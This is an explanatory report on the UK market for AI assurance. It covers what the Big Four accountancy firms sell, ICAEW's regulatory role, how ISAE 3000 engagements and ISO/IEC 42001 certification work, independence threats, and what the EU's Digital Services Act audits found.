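# The Big Four's AI assurance services and ICAEW's case for a role for accountants

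## What is AI assurance, and what are ICAEW and the Big Four?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the controls around it, so that other people can decide how far to trust the system. A control is a procedure, such as testing a model for bias before release, meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem. Sellers of AI assurance in the UK include the Big Four accountancy networks (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG), small specialist companies, standards bodies and businesses that build AI. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) wants accountants to help shape the market.

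Suppose a retailer buys software to rank job applicants. The seller promises that the software finds good candidates and treats men and women alike. The retailer did not build the model and has never seen the data behind it, and the seller has an interest in describing it favourably. So the retailer wants an outsider to check the seller's claims. The outsider could feed the software test applications and compare the rankings of men and women, read the seller's own test records, or find out whether the hiring team ever overrules a ranking.

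ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) quotes Lukasz Szpruch, a programme director at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He told an ICAEW conference that if a vendor calls its system fair and unbiased, the buyer "must have reasons to trust that".

Szpruch also said that AI assurance has no fixed definition. His working definition is an evidence-based process of evaluating AI against declared objectives and against legal, technical and ethical requirements, to build justifiable confidence in the system throughout its life. Under this definition, an evaluator needs a stated objective or requirement to measure against and has to know exactly what the system is for. Szpruch called the performance evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, the documents the company publishes about its models, useful but very generic. Good general test results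 for the retailer's software would not show how it treats applicants for warehouse jobs in Leeds.

Other speakers at the conference defined the scope of assurance differently. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner for algorithm and AI assurance, said the work should establish whether the system operates as intended, whether its data represent the people it will affect, whether the controls suit the risks, and whether the technical documentation is good enough to audit. Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, also included the client's decision about whether to run the risk at all. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) said that his organisation usually avoids the word "assurance" and talks about "conformity assessment".

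Buyers have no settled idea of what AI assurance covers either. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Familiarity was 98% for risk assessments, 94% for performance testing, 62% for bias audits and 35% for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. "Algorithm audit", another common label, has no single agreed method. A company that asks two suppliers for AI assurance may well receive proposals for quite different work.

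### Advice, assurance engagements, certification and accreditation

Much of the confusion comes from four services that suppliers sell or describe in similar language.

A consultant giving advice might help the retailer write a policy on AI in hiring, choose between vendors or design a bias test. The retailer decides what to do with the recommendations, and no outsider has to rely on the consultant's opinion. DSIT still counts consulting, training and help with setting up processes as one of the two main groups of AI assurance services, alongside technical tools for assessing systems. A firm can therefore "supply AI assurance", as British officials use the term, without checking anything.

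In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner reports a conclusion on a stated subject, measured against stated criteria, for other people to use. The practitioner might conclude, for example, that an AI vendor carried out the bias tests it had described, on every release between January and June. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Independence is essential, and it is in doubt when the practitioner's own firm designed the bias tests.

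Certification is a body's formal statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk processes and reviews for AI. BSI was certifying organisations against it by July 2025. If the retailer's vendor holds such a certificate, the retailer learns that the vendor manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not whether the ranking model is fair. McGarr said at the ICAEW conference that BSI uses "testing" for products and "certification" for organisations.

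Accreditation assesses whether a certification or testing body is competent and impartial. In the UK, this is done by the national accreditation service, UKAS. UKAS might accredit the body that certifies the vendor, but it would not assess the vendor's software. Accreditation for AI assurance was still limited when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025. UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Certificates for individual competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and the government found their quality hard to judge.

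### ICAEW as membership body and regulator

ICAEW dates from 1880 and holds a Royal Charter. It has more than 211,600 members and students around the world, according to its *Regulation and Conduct Annual Report 2025*. Its members are individuals who have qualified as chartered accountants. Deloitte's UK firm employs many of them, but the firm itself comes under ICAEW's oversight by registering or obtaining authorisation for particular kinds of work.

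As a membership body, ICAEW trains, supports and represents accountants, which includes telling the government that they have something to offer in AI assurance. As a regulator, it authorises, inspects and disciplines people and firms that do work the law restricts. This work includes statutory audit (the audit that company law requires), the audit of local public bodies, insolvency, investment business advice and legal services such as probate. At the end of 2025, ICAEW had 1,835 firms registered for statutory audit, 1,507 authorised for investment business and 321 authorised for probate. It also licensed 761 individual insolvency practitioners.

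ICAEW both promotes and regulates the same people, and these roles are in tension. To manage this, it keeps regulation in a separate department under a Regulatory Board. Lay members hold at least half the board's seats, and a lay chair has the casting vote. Fees from regulated firms and individuals pay for the regulatory work, which outside regulators also inspect. The separation is incomplete because the Regulatory Board, though independent of ICAEW's main board, is accountable to it.

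Anyone in the UK may use the title "accountant" without being regulated, but "chartered accountant" is a protected title, as ICAEW pointed out to the government in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). AI assurance has no such protected title. In *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the technology trade association techUK complains that the field has "no agreed competency framework" and "no professional body to set and uphold standards". In 2026, a consortium under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, began work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

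### Who supervises the Big Four's UK firms?

Each of the Big Four is a network of legally separate national firms. The firms share a name and many methods, and a central company that doesn't serve clients coordinates them. Each firm signs its own contracts and answers to its own country's regulators. So when a US or Canadian firm launches an AI assurance service, it is offering that service to its own clients. The UK firm with the same name may already sell something similar, may follow later, or may never offer it. Only the UK firm's own material can confirm what it sells, and only the UK firm's work comes under the British arrangements described here.

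Those arrangements are extensive for audit. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, places all four firms in its top tier, along with BDO and Forvis Mazars (FRC, 2025). It inspects their audits of public interest entities, a legal category that includes UK-listed companies, banks and certain insurers (*Annual Review of Audit Quality*, 2026). It delegates much of the responsibility for other audits to ICAEW and three similar bodies, but remains "ultimately responsible" for what they do (*The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies*, 2026).

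Both regulators can therefore review a Big Four firm's audits. In the FRC's inspection report on Deloitte, the firm noted that 95% of its inspected public interest audits had earned one of the FRC's better grades, and that ICAEW's reviewers had rated 90% of the other audits they examined as good or generally acceptable. These grades are for financial audits and don't measure how well Deloitte tests algorithms.

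AI assurance is not on the list of work that ICAEW authorises, or in the FRC's (2022) schedule of functions and powers, which covers audit, accounting standards, company reporting and actuaries. Judging by these lists, a Big Four firm needs no licence from either regulator to sell AI assurance in the UK, and neither regulator has a programme for inspecting that work as it inspects audits.

ICAEW can still discipline its members, and the firms it supervises, when they fall short of professional standards, and its code of ethics applies to members whatever service they provide. In 2025 one firm accepted a £1.2m fine, ICAEW's highest ever, over seriously defective audit work that involved independence problems. Under an arrangement with the professional bodies, the FRC can also investigate misconduct by accountants and their firms in cases that raise important public interest issues. But discipline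 usually starts with a complaint or a visible failure, whereas audit inspections take place even when nobody has complained. If the person who tested the model is a data scientist who is not an ICAEW member, ICAEW has to act mainly through the firm.

Routine checks could grow in one place, ICAEW's Practice Assurance scheme, which supports standards in general accountancy work outside the restricted areas. ICAEW concedes that its reviewers have lately spent "a disproportionate amount of time" on money-laundering compliance during the scheme's visits. The government has decided to move that task to the Financial Conduct Authority, probably no earlier than 2028, and ICAEW is rethinking what the visits should cover. After the move, reviewers would have time to look at AI assurance, if ICAEW chose to include it.

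### How big is the UK market?

The standard figures come from the 2024 study, for which DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to do the economic analysis. The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK and employed 12,572 people to do this work. Only 84 of the firms were specialists, up from 17 in a government study of the AI sector in 2023. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The Big Four are presumably among the diversified firms.

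The number of independent checkers must be well below 524. Developers form the largest group of suppliers, and although they know their own systems best, theirs are the claims a buyer wants checked. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. The UK government itself describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market. It also counts 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, which suggests that many of the 524 are based abroad. The workforce estimate is odder, because specialists and developers account for 96% of it, leaving roughly 500 people for the other 215 firms. Either the large professional services firms had very few people on this work in 2024, or the method undercounted them.

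The study put the whole market's gross value added at about £1.01bn. Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other businesses, so a firm that bills £10m and pays outside suppliers £4m adds £6m. Total revenue in the market would therefore be higher than £1.01bn. People often mistake the figure for revenue. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), for instance, gives it as "estimated revenues of just over £1bn". The mistake is understandable because DSIT's executive summary doesn't name the measure, although the body of the study does.

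The government has published two very different figures for the size of the UK's AI assurance market in 2035. The 2024 study gave £6.53bn, and the 2025 roadmap gave more than £18.8bn. Both are gross value added, so the gap comes from the assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the market reaches £6.53bn if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers still in place. The study's ministerial foreword made this less clear by saying that the market could pass £6.53bn "if action is taken". The roadmap's figure depends on a much bigger condition, that the country addresses the barriers to widespread AI adoption in general, which would increase the amount of AI to check.

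The lower figure implies growth of about 18% a year for eleven years from £1.01bn in 2024, and the higher one about 30%. The higher figure is better read as a description of success than as a prediction. Neither is an estimate of demand for independent checks alone, because the £1.01bn already includes advice, training and the developers' own products.

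## What do the four firms sell, and can they assure AI they also advise on?

All four firms sell both advice on AI and checks on it. A firm can properly do both if it never reports on its own work. The rules are strict when the client is a listed company whose accounts the firm audits, and looser for most other clients. It is hard to tell how well the firms keep the two services separate, because none of them names a formal AI assurance client or publishes an assurance report in its launch announcements and service descriptions.

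### Why the firms want the work

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, *Financial Times*, June 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services. The firms hoped their reputations in financial audit would win them work checking whether systems such as self-driving cars and cancer-detection programs perform as intended. They also wanted to avoid losing this work to start-ups. Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, expected demand from companies that use AI for critical functions, and eventually from consumers who rely on it for their health or finances.

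Kissin compared the plan with the firms' move into sustainability assurance, which brought in new income when companies began paying for checks on their environmental, social and governance figures. The comparison is fair commercially, but assuring AI is different work because a model may behave differently after its next update, whereas a company's carbon emissions for last year are fixed.

Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, told Kissin that models will not always react the same way in a given situation because they keep taking in data and developing. An audit firm could also face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong. He thought neither EY nor its three rivals were ready to give "complete assurance" over a model. The services the firms later launched mostly fit his caution, since their formal conclusions tend to cover the controls around a model.

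### PwC

PwC launched "Assurance for AI" in the United States on 3 June 2025 (PwC, 2025), in Canada on 17 June (PwC Canada, 2025) and in the UK on 22 July (PwC UK, 2025). The US and Canadian firms list almost the same services, including a view on whether an AI system is robust and fair, reviews of its governance and data, and a comparison of the client's procedures with emerging standards. Both firms describe these as independent assurance plus related services, but neither specifies which items end in a formal conclusion.

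PwC UK distinguishes formal assurance from advisory work. Its formal assurance covers "relevant AI controls" and follows professional standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which issues ISAE 3000. Its advisory services, which it says it has sold for years, include testing how accurate, fair, explainable and robust an AI system is.

For the retailer with the hiring software, PwC UK could report formally on whether the vendor had run its bias tests before each release. Most people would want to know whether the software ranks men and women alike. PwC UK would treat that job as advisory testing, outside its formal service, and give the retailer findings for its own use.

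Marc Bena, chief technology officer of PwC UK's audit practice, said that companies were building trial versions of AI products but were hesitant about "pressing go". The firm expects assurance to reassure a client's stakeholders, but did not specify who would receive the report. None of the three firms named a client.

### KPMG

KPMG's US firm added AI assurance to an existing suite, AI Trust, on 25 September 2025. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists four offerings:

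- risk assessments of models, with tests of controls and statistical tests of performance
- model validation, which checks a model's accuracy, its assumptions and its compliance with regulation
- assessments of AI-related changes that could affect the controls over a company's financial reporting
- attestation, the American term for formal assurance, against a defined standard or framework.

KPMG uses the words "formal, independent assurance" only for attestation. The frameworks it names include SOC, a family of reports that service companies give their customers about their controls, and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Most of these frameworks deal with security and IT operations, so the retailer would learn little about bias from a clean report against one of them. The validation work examines the model more directly, but KPMG doesn't promise outsiders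 a conclusion from it. The firm aims the whole range at boards, audit committees and executives, and it named no client.

KPMG's UK firm describes its service in *Building confidence in your AI assurance journey*. Its assurance team offers to evaluate a client's AI governance, strengthen the client's controls and provide independent assurance over the client's responsible use of AI. The client can then show its customers that they can trust its AI products. KPMG doesn't give a launch date, name a client or provide a sample report, and it doesn't explain whether one client could buy all three services for the same system.

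### Deloitte

Deloitte has no comparable launch date. Judging by who leads it, the firm's UK practice grew out of work on algorithms that trade in financial markets. Deloitte's profile *Mark Cankett* lists algorithmic trading as the specialism of the partner who led the practice's development. Arena International's profile *Roger Smith* describes an associate director in Deloitte's markets group who helped design the firm's method for auditing AI.

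Trading firms have long needed model validation, in which people who did not build a model check its design, data and output. They also face the problem that worries Morgan, because their models change often. Deloitte's *Managing model risk in electronic trading algorithms* summarises industry guidance on such changes. A firm may deploy an urgent update before validating it, provided the firm reviews the effect of the change and has controls in place. If the code changes too fast for the documents to keep up, validators can read the code itself.

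Deloitte's current service, set out in *AI Assurance*, covers governance, legal compliance, technical robustness and controls over algorithms. According to a January 2026 recruitment notice, *Assistant Manager- Algorithm & Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assurance*, the firm's London team tests controls and provides assurance on whether large technology platforms comply with EU laws, including the Digital Services Act. That act requires platforms to publish their audit reports, so outsiders can read some of the formal work that firms do in this area.

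Deloitte's *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models* also describes a review for an unnamed financial services company. The company wanted to sell products developed with an outside provider's machine learning model, and its risk committee hired Deloitte to look at the model first. Deloitte examined the provider's data, its modelling process and how it produced results, using procedures that Deloitte had written itself. It reported its findings to the client, which used them in its decision on the new products.

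The provider gave Deloitte full access to its documents and a member of staff to explain them, but Deloitte found that the provider had documented its processes poorly and did not understand what records an assurance engagement would need. The client had not asked for a formal assurance opinion and Deloitte did not give one, so the most detailed public example of Deloitte examining a particular model is advice rather than assurance.

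Public bodies can buy similar work through the UK government's online marketplace. Deloitte offers *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Machine Learning Testing* there at £450 "a unit a day". The service tests for malfunctions, bias and data security problems, and Deloitte describes it as both testing and advisory.

Kingsley Napley's *When AI gets it wrong* (2025) describes how readers found invented quotations and citations in an "assurance review" that Deloitte Australia had written for a government department with the help of generative AI. This is weak evidence about the London team's testing, because it involved a different national firm and a different kind of work. But it counts against the argument that a famous audit brand is enough reason to trust a report.

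### EY

EY announced its AI assurance services worldwide on 7 April 2026, in a press release mainly about the AI agents it was building into its own audits, which involve 130,000 staff and 160,000 engagements (EY, 2026). The services cover AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. EY offers them to "audit and non-audit clients" and says they help organisations assess their readiness and manage risk, which sounds closer to advice than to a formal conclusion. EY named no client and did not specify who would receive a report. The release came from EY's central company, so it doesn't establish what the UK firm sells.

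In the United States, EY also markets a service called "Know Your AI", whose launch date is unclear. EY's *Know Your AI* promotes evidence, controls and human oversight as the basis of accountability, which could describe either advice or assurance. EY's *Assuring AI* identifies formal work more clearly, listing SOC reports, attestations and ISO certification among the US firm's wider assurance services.

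EY argued more strongly during 2026 that companies need outside proof. In September it released a survey whose headline finding was that companies were adopting autonomous AI faster than they could oversee it (EY, 2026). In October it published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence*, in which Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026) wrote that "trust must now be proven" and included independent assurance as one way to prove it.

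*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1bn. Of these companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, yet 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material harm. Among those that put AI through a formal assurance review before deployment, 92% found problems. This is a good argument for reviewing AI before using it, but it doesn't show that the reviewer must come from outside the company. EY has an interest in companies using outside reviewers.

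### Who advises on ISO/IEC 42001, and who certifies?

The networks have taken different approaches to the AI management standard. Some national firms help clients meet it, some issue certificates, and several have obtained certificates themselves.

| Network | Prepares clients | Issues certificates | Certified itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Canada, for clients it does not certify | Canada | Taiwan |
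| KPMG | Australia and the US | None found | Australia, the US, Canada and KPMG International |
| EY | Czech Republic | EY CertifyPoint, based in Amsterdam | None found |
| Deloitte | Promotes the standard; no specific service found | None found | None found |

None of the national firms in the table is British, although EY CertifyPoint works internationally.

EY CertifyPoint is a separate legal entity within the EY organisation, which EY describes as accredited, independent and impartial. In EY's *How can ISO certifications help you compete?* (2026), CertifyPoint lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an area of experience and reports accreditation from several national bodies, but doesn't specify that the accreditation covers this standard. According to a footnote, CertifyPoint gives no advice itself, but its auditors are EY advisers with experience of implementing the same standards. CertifyPoint may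 not certify any area where EY helped with implementation. EY's Czech firm sells certification and implementation together in *ISO Management System Certification, Implementation, and Training*, so its clients depend on EY to apply that rule.

PwC Canada (2026) launched its certification service on 10 February 2026. It described the service as the first "accreditation services" of their kind from a Big Four firm in North America, although it sells certification and did not name the body that had accredited it. It said that certification gives assurance that a company's AI systems "are designed and managed responsibly", which is a generous reading of a certificate for a management system. According to PwC Canada's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, the firm will design a management system or carry out internal audits only for clients that it does not certify.

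KPMG mostly uses its own certificates to sell advice. *KPMG Australia achieves world-first in responsible AI certification* (2024) reported that the Australian firm was the first organisation in the world to meet the standard. *Trusted AI ISO Certification* (KPMG Australia, 2026) claims only that the firm was the first in Australia, and offers clients "end-to-end support" towards their own certificates. In November 2025, KPMG announced the US firm's certification and promised clients a "patent-pending methodology" for earning theirs (KPMG, 2025). Schellman Compliance, an American company, certified both the US firm and the network's central body (KPMG, 2025). The Canadian firm followed in August 2026 (KPMG Canada, 2026). Having been through the process must help KPMG guide others through it, but it is weaker evidence that KPMG can judge someone else's AI.

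PwC's Taiwanese firm obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the testing company SGS, according to SGS's *PwC Taiwan Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Certification* (2026). Deloitte's only visible activity is promotion, as in Business Cafe's *Deloitte highlights importance of AI governance as ISO 42001 gains relevance*.

### The self-review threat

Suppose a firm's consultants design the retailer's bias test in March, and in September the retailer asks the same firm for independent assurance that its controls over bias are adequate. If the test is weak, the assurance team has to tell the retailer that the firm's own consultants sold it bad advice. The team might avoid saying so, or it might miss the weakness because it learned to test for bias from the same manual as the consultants. Accountants call this a self-review threat, the risk that a firm will not fairly judge something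 it helped design or advised on.

Several of the firms offer both to help design a client's AI controls and to assure them. In *Algorithm assurance*, Deloitte's Irish firm offers to help design a client's control framework for algorithms, test the controls, and give independent assurance that the framework meets current standards. KPMG Australia's consultants will draft a client's AI policies, and the same list of services includes assurance that the client's governance is adequate. KPMG's UK firm bases its work on its own framework of AI risks and controls, so it may end up measuring a client against criteria that KPMG wrote. These offers don't show that a firm has designed and then assured the same control, only that a client could easily ask for both.

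The firms also do more with AI than advise on it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) describes their push into managed services, in which a firm runs a task such as money-laundering checks for the client, often with AI agents that the firm built. PwC wants this work to produce 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and KPMG wants 15% to 20% of its US consulting fees from it. The contracts run for years and can bundle advice, tax and assurance. They also let a firm see the client's problems up close, which gives it chances to sell more services. Laurie Hollingworth, who leads managed services for EY in the Americas, said that "you become part of the fabric of their operation". A firm in that position is poorly placed to check the client's work independently.

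All four firms earn less from assurance than from consulting, which brings in almost half of global revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte. A firm that hopes to win a large contract to run a client's AI has a financial reason not to upset that client with a critical report, even on a system it did not help build.

The firms' alliances with technology companies create a similar problem. EY built the AI agents for its own audits on Microsoft's platforms, and Microsoft's commercial chief praised EY in the launch announcement. In March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA named EY a partner of the year, as EY (2026) announced. KPMG runs its AI Trust services on technology from Microsoft, Google and others. If EY had to report on a client's chatbot that ran on Microsoft's platform, a finding that the platform was unreliable would embarrass an ally and raise questions about EY's own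 audits, even though EY would not be reviewing its own work.

### What the independence rules cover

The strictest independence rules apply to financial auditors. Under the FRC's Ethical Standard, the auditor of a UK public interest entity may sell that client only non-audit services on a permitted list. Fees for most of these services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The list allows some assurance on operational controls if the work is closely linked to the audit. An auditor could perhaps report on an AI system that feeds a bank's accounts, but reporting on a retailer's hiring software would be harder to justify under the list. US rules generally bar auditors from designing financial information systems for the listed companies they audit.

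The firms' own wording reflects these limits. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* says the leader of the firm's global AI specialists has a team that assesses AI systems but advises only "non-attest clients" on large AI strategy and governance projects. These are clients for which Deloitte does no audit or other formal assurance. EY and PwC Canada offer AI services to audit clients too, and have to decide case by case which services the rules permit.

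When the client is not an audit client, the main rules come from the international code of ethics for accountants, on which ICAEW models its own. The code covers the retailer's problem directly, as one of its examples of a self-review threat is a firm designing IT controls and then issuing an assurance report on them. It doesn't ban the combination in every case, but the firm must judge how serious the threat is and then remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. Using separate teams can count as a safeguard. However, a firm may not take management decisions about what it reports on, which should rule out assuring an AI process that it runs for the client.

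Certification bodies work under another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It treats advice from a related company as a threat to impartiality, and its recognised remedy is a gap of at least two years between the advice and the certificate.

Mark Cankett of Deloitte told the conference covered by ICAEW that accountants could reuse much of this structure, including its rules on independence and conflicts of interest. He is right that few AI specialists start with anything so developed. But the independence rules apply only to assurance engagements, whatever the firm calls its service. Deloitte's review of the machine learning model and PwC UK's advisory tests of fairness fall outside them, although accountants must still be objective in such work. A buyer who sees "AI assurance" on a proposal could easily assume more protection than the contract provides.

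The rules also apply mainly to the firm's ties to its client. They may not apply to an alliance with the company that supplied the client's AI, unless the firm itself decides that the alliance threatens its judgement.

Outsiders can rarely check these decisions. UK companies must disclose what they pay their auditor for other services, so a shareholder can see when an auditor also earns large fees from advice. They don't have to disclose such fees when the firm assuring their AI is not their auditor. A large company may also have few firms to choose from. If one of the four audits its accounts, another built its AI and a third advised on the controls, only the fourth has no stake in the result.

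## How does an engagement work, and what does its report or certificate prove?

An assurance report proves something only about the subject and period it covers, judged against its criteria. It shows that a model is accurate, fair or safe only if the criteria cover the model's results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't show this, because it covers how an organisation manages its AI. The best public evidence of how the Big Four handle algorithms comes from the EU's audits of large online platforms. In those audits, the firms found many legal failings but declined to give assurance on the algorithms.

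### The steps of an ISAE 3000 engagement

For example, a lender might use a model to approve or refuse personal loans. One of its controls requires staff to run a bias test every quarter and report the result to the risk committee. A bank that funds the loans wants an outsider to confirm that the control works, so the lender hires an accountancy firm. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out what the firm must do.

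The firm first decides whether it can accept the engagement. Its team must follow the international code of ethics for accountants, or rules at least as demanding, and the firm must have a system for controlling the quality of its work. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use the standard if they meet equivalent requirements. If the firm's own consultants designed the bias test, the firm must address the risk of reviewing its own work (the self-review threat) or decline the engagement. It also needs to know that the lender will provide the necessary evidence.

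The subject matter here is how the quarterly control operated from January to December. The criteria, or benchmarks for judging it, are that staff ran the specified test on each quarter's loan decisions and that the committee received each result within 30 days. In an attestation engagement, the most common kind, the lender states that it met the criteria and the firm reports on whether that statement is right. In a direct engagement, the firm itself measures the subject matter against the criteria.

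An engagement can give reasonable or limited assurance, and neither makes the firm's conclusion certain. For reasonable assurance, the firm must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, it does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

**Evidence.** The firm considers how the lender's statement could be wrong. For example, staff might have missed a quarter, tested the wrong data or backdated a report. For reasonable assurance, the firm might check the system logs for all four test dates, read the committee's minutes and rerun one test from the original loan decisions. For limited assurance, it might interview the risk manager and read the four test reports. The team can use a data scientist as an expert, but the firm remains responsible for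 the conclusion.

**Conclusion and report.** The two levels of assurance lead to differently worded conclusions. For the lender, they might read:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the lender operated its bias-testing control, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria."
- Limited assurance: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender failed to operate its bias-testing control, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria."

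The first conclusion is a positive opinion. In the second, the firm reports that it found no significant problem, which gives the bank little assurance if the firm checked very little. So the bank should also read the report's description of the work.

A firm that finds problems can give a qualified conclusion, which means the lender met the criteria except on a particular point. It can also give an adverse conclusion, which means the lender failed overall. If the firm can't get enough evidence, it may have to state that it can't reach a conclusion, or withdraw from the engagement. The standard doesn't cover consulting, such as PwC UK's advisory tests of fairness.

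### How a clean report can coexist with a failed bias test

The lender's staff ran all four tests and sent all four results to the committee. The firm checks this and gives a clean conclusion with reasonable assurance.

But the tests show that the lender approved 30% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, a ratio of 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination in hiring, and the bank might reasonably apply the same threshold to loans. If 1,000 people applied from each group, the lender would have had to approve 320 from the first group, instead of 300, to reach 0.8.

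The firm's conclusion is still correct, because staff ran the test and reported the result, as the control required. The control didn't require anyone to act on a bad result. The firm would see the 0.75 when it read the test reports and should raise it with the lender's managers, but the bank could read the clean conclusion and never learn about the disparity.

A stronger control would require the committee to investigate any ratio below 0.8, and the firm could then report on whether the committee had done so. The bank could also ask for a conclusion on the ratio itself, with 0.8 as the criterion, and the lender would fail that test.

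### Why suitable criteria are hard to find for AI

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor of financial accounts can start from detailed accounting rules that people have debated for decades. Most questions about AI have no comparable rules, and reasonable measures can give opposite answers.

Suppose that 375 of the 1,000 applicants in the first group would repay a loan, compared with 500 of the 1,000 in the second. If the lender approves 80% of those who would repay in each group and nobody else, it makes the same 300 and 400 approvals. The lender fails a test of equal approval rates but passes a test of whether applicants who would repay have an equal chance of a loan, so the result depends largely on which criterion is chosen. The second test is also hard to check, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused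 would have repaid.

Laws and standards don't yet settle which criteria to use. The rules on bias in hiring software in New York City, Colorado and Illinois require different measurements, according to EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper produced with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants. The UK government concedes that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear which standards AI systems and their assurers should have to meet. It also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A client can write its own criteria and has an incentive to choose ones it will pass. The practitioner must refuse unsuitable criteria, but has few agreed benchmarks to cite if the client objects.

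The paper by EY and ACCA offers a useful way to work out what a service covers. It divides AI assessments into three types:

- Governance assessments examine whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and people to manage its AI.
- Conformity assessments examine whether it complies with a law, standard or other requirement.
- Performance assessments measure how well the system does its job, including its accuracy and whether it discriminates.

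The report on the lender's quarterly control is mainly a governance assessment, while the 0.75 ratio is a performance result. The types can overlap. EY gives the example of an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers both governance and conformity. The paper warns policymakers about "expectation gaps", in which people believe an assessment covers more than it does. The funding bank would be making this mistake if it took the clean report as proof of fair lending.

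### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

An organisation that wants a certificate first defines the certificate's scope. The lender might include its personal loans business but not mortgages, in which case the certificate would not cover the mortgage model. The organisation also lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out any of those in the standard's annex.

The certifier then audits the management system in two stages. In stage 1 it reads the lender's documents and judges whether the lender is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 it interviews staff and inspects records to check whether the system works in practice. The lender must deal with any major failure before it receives a certificate, which normally lasts three years. At least once a year, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. It carries out a fuller recertification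 audit before the certificate expires.

Since July 2025, certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). The main addition concerns competence. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the special problems the standard addresses. An auditor experienced in certifying factories' quality systems would still have a lot to learn before certifying the lender.

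Better auditors should make the certificate more reliable, but they don't change what it certifies. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the lender to assess its AI risks, set objectives, monitor results and correct problems. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. The lender could find the 0.75 ratio, record it, make someone responsible for it, document its reasons for accepting the risk for now, and still keep its certificate. The certifier also works from samples, so it might never look closely at the loan model.

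To learn about the model, the bank would need someone to test it. BSI sells such testing as a separate service, which examines algorithms, models and datasets and measures bias using another standard, ISO/IEC 24027.

### What the EU's platform audits show

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The act covers illegal content, advertising, the protection of children and much else, and only some of its obligations concern algorithms. The first audits assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

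Eight of the services in the first round, published in late 2024, were social media platforms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists their auditors:

| Auditor | Platforms |
|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| KPMG | TikTok |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn |
| FTI Consulting, which is not an accountancy network | X |

PwC audited none of the eight. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-round auditors worked under ISAE 3000. EU rules require reasonable assurance.

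The auditors were willing to fail their clients. In the first round, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG, counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round, 19 of which received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

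These totals make compliance look worse than it was, because failing a few obligations can turn the overall opinion negative. On individual obligations, 79% of the second-round opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% in the first round. In the second round, services most often failed the obligation to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they had reported, and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on this.

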